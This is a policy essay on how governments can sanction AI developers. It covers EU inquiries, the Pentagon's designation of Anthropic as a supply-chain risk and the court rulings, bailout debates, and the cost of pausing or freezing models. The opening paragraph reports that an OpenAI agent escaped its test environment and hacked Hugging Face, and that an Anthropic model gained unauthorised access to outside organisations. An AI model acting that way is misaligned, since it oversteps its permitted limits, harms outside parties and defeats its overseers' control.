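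Two incidents over the summer provided a harder test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the requests went to both companies and concerned these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient.

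Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to keep such threats in the background while a firm is cooperating. Regnier's remark may have reminded developers that the power exists, but it will also make the Commission look weak if the Commission does nothing after a similar incident.

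Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the OpenAI agent escaped during testing, while the Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability on the market. Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request.

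In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as questioning the two companies, and civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement. Three months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to escalate, since ASIC took three years to get undertakings from two banks over charging fees for no service.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

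The American government has acted far more drastically against a leading developer, but in a dispute over a contract. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. Officials objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

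According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

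Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

Many civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to stop using it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue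 in 2026.

The courts have since disagreed about the designation. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had not given the company a hearing first. Officials had warned that Anthropic might sabotage or disable Claude during a military operation, but Lin found undisputed evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. She also pointed out that a senior official had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

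The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under the other law, reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

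Much of the appeals court's disagreement was over whether the law applies only to hostile acts. The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. The majority thought this covered a supplier that openly limits what its product will do, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, sides with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that ordinary licensing terms could now count as a security risk.

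The government can make its case without suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin stressed it had always been free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

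On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

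The dispute shows that a government will try to severely damage one of its own leading developers, despite the rivalry with China. The US government could do so partly because it had other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many to choose from. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, a description no American official had used for HSBC.

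But the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. Soon after the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, in April, officials were discussing how agencies could use it. A developer may be much harder to exclude when its model is clearly better than its rivals' models, rather than just as good.

The case is also a poor guide to how officials would enforce safety rules. Anthropic had broken no such rule, and by its own account it was being punished for keeping safeguards. Other developers might conclude that quarreling with the government as a customer is dangerous, but that would give them no reason to test their models more carefully. The government also skipped the middle of the pyramid. Both procurement laws allow exclusion only if officials find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record showing which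 of these measures the Pentagon had considered.

### Whether AI developers are too big to fail

Public debate about the importance of AI developers has mostly concerned bailouts. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout. He counted at least five major American developers and wrote, "If one fails, others will take its place." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed his company should be allowed to fail if it made bad mistakes, and said other companies would serve its customers.

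That month, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, argued in *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* that the government was already protecting AI companies with public money and favourable regulatory changes. If they are right, officials might treat a leading developer as too important to punish even when it is far from needing a rescue.

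Sacks and Altman both had reason to play down the risk to taxpayers, but civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude, which supports the two men's claim that one developer can replace another, at least for office work. Kak and Myers West are more persuasive about the industry as a whole. A government that has promoted data centres and resisted foreign fines is unlikely to welcome a sanction that slows every developer at once, though it may tolerate one that moves customers from one American company to another.

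Bankruptcy also differs from a safety sanction because a buyer can keep a bankrupt developer's models running, so customers may barely notice. If a regulator withdraws a model because it is dangerous, nobody can be allowed to run it. It may therefore be safe to let a developer fail but still difficult to sanction it.

### Pausing a model, limiting its use or refusing its release

Suppose that 10,000 businesses use a developer's newest model and that pausing it for a month would prevent $200 million of expected harm. 8,000 of them could switch to a rival for $5,000 each. The other 2,000 have built agents around the model and would lose $200,000 each. The pause would cost customers $440 million (8,000 × $5,000 + 2,000 × $200,000), which is more than the harm it would prevent, so a regulator that considered only total costs and benefits would not order it.

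If the developer's previous model is safe and stays available, all 10,000 businesses can fall back on it at an average cost of $8,000, or $80 million in total. The regulator would then go ahead with the pause. A pause is therefore most credible soon after a release, before customers rely on what only the new model can do. A rule requiring developers to keep an older model running would extend that period.

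Limiting deployment disrupts customers less. A regulator could let existing users stay but bar new ones, as happened with DeepSeek in South Korea. For a fast-growing developer, this could be far more severe than a fine. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion might be on course to reach a rate of $40 billion within six months. If growth is steady, a six-month freeze on new users would cost it about $5 billion in sales, more than eight times the $600 million that the EU could fine it.

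Like the cap on Wells Fargo, such a freeze would keep costing the developer money until it fixed the problem. But it would not stop existing users from misusing the model, so it suits management failures better than immediate dangers. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as growth. A developer barred from adding customers could still sell more to the ones it has, unless the limit covered total use or computing power.

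Daily fines would be easier to impose but might not matter to the largest companies. Mills reports that a bill introduced in September by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum, one violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, or 0.02 percent of Alphabet's revenue. The developer in the previous example would lose more than that in four days of an average freeze.

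Requiring approval before release causes the least disruption, as it does with new medicines. The main pressure on the regulator would come from competition with rivals. If approval takes three months and a foreign competitor is only three months behind, ministers will be tempted to overrule a refusal. Evaluators also need enough staff to decide promptly and on good evidence, or they will approve models they haven't properly examined.

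Regulators can make all three measures easier to use by preparing customers for them, much as Victoria's casino regulator prepared a replacement manager for Crown. Hospitals, banks and public agencies could keep a contract with a second developer and practise switching to it once a year. Developers would know that each successful drill reduced the harm of pausing a model.
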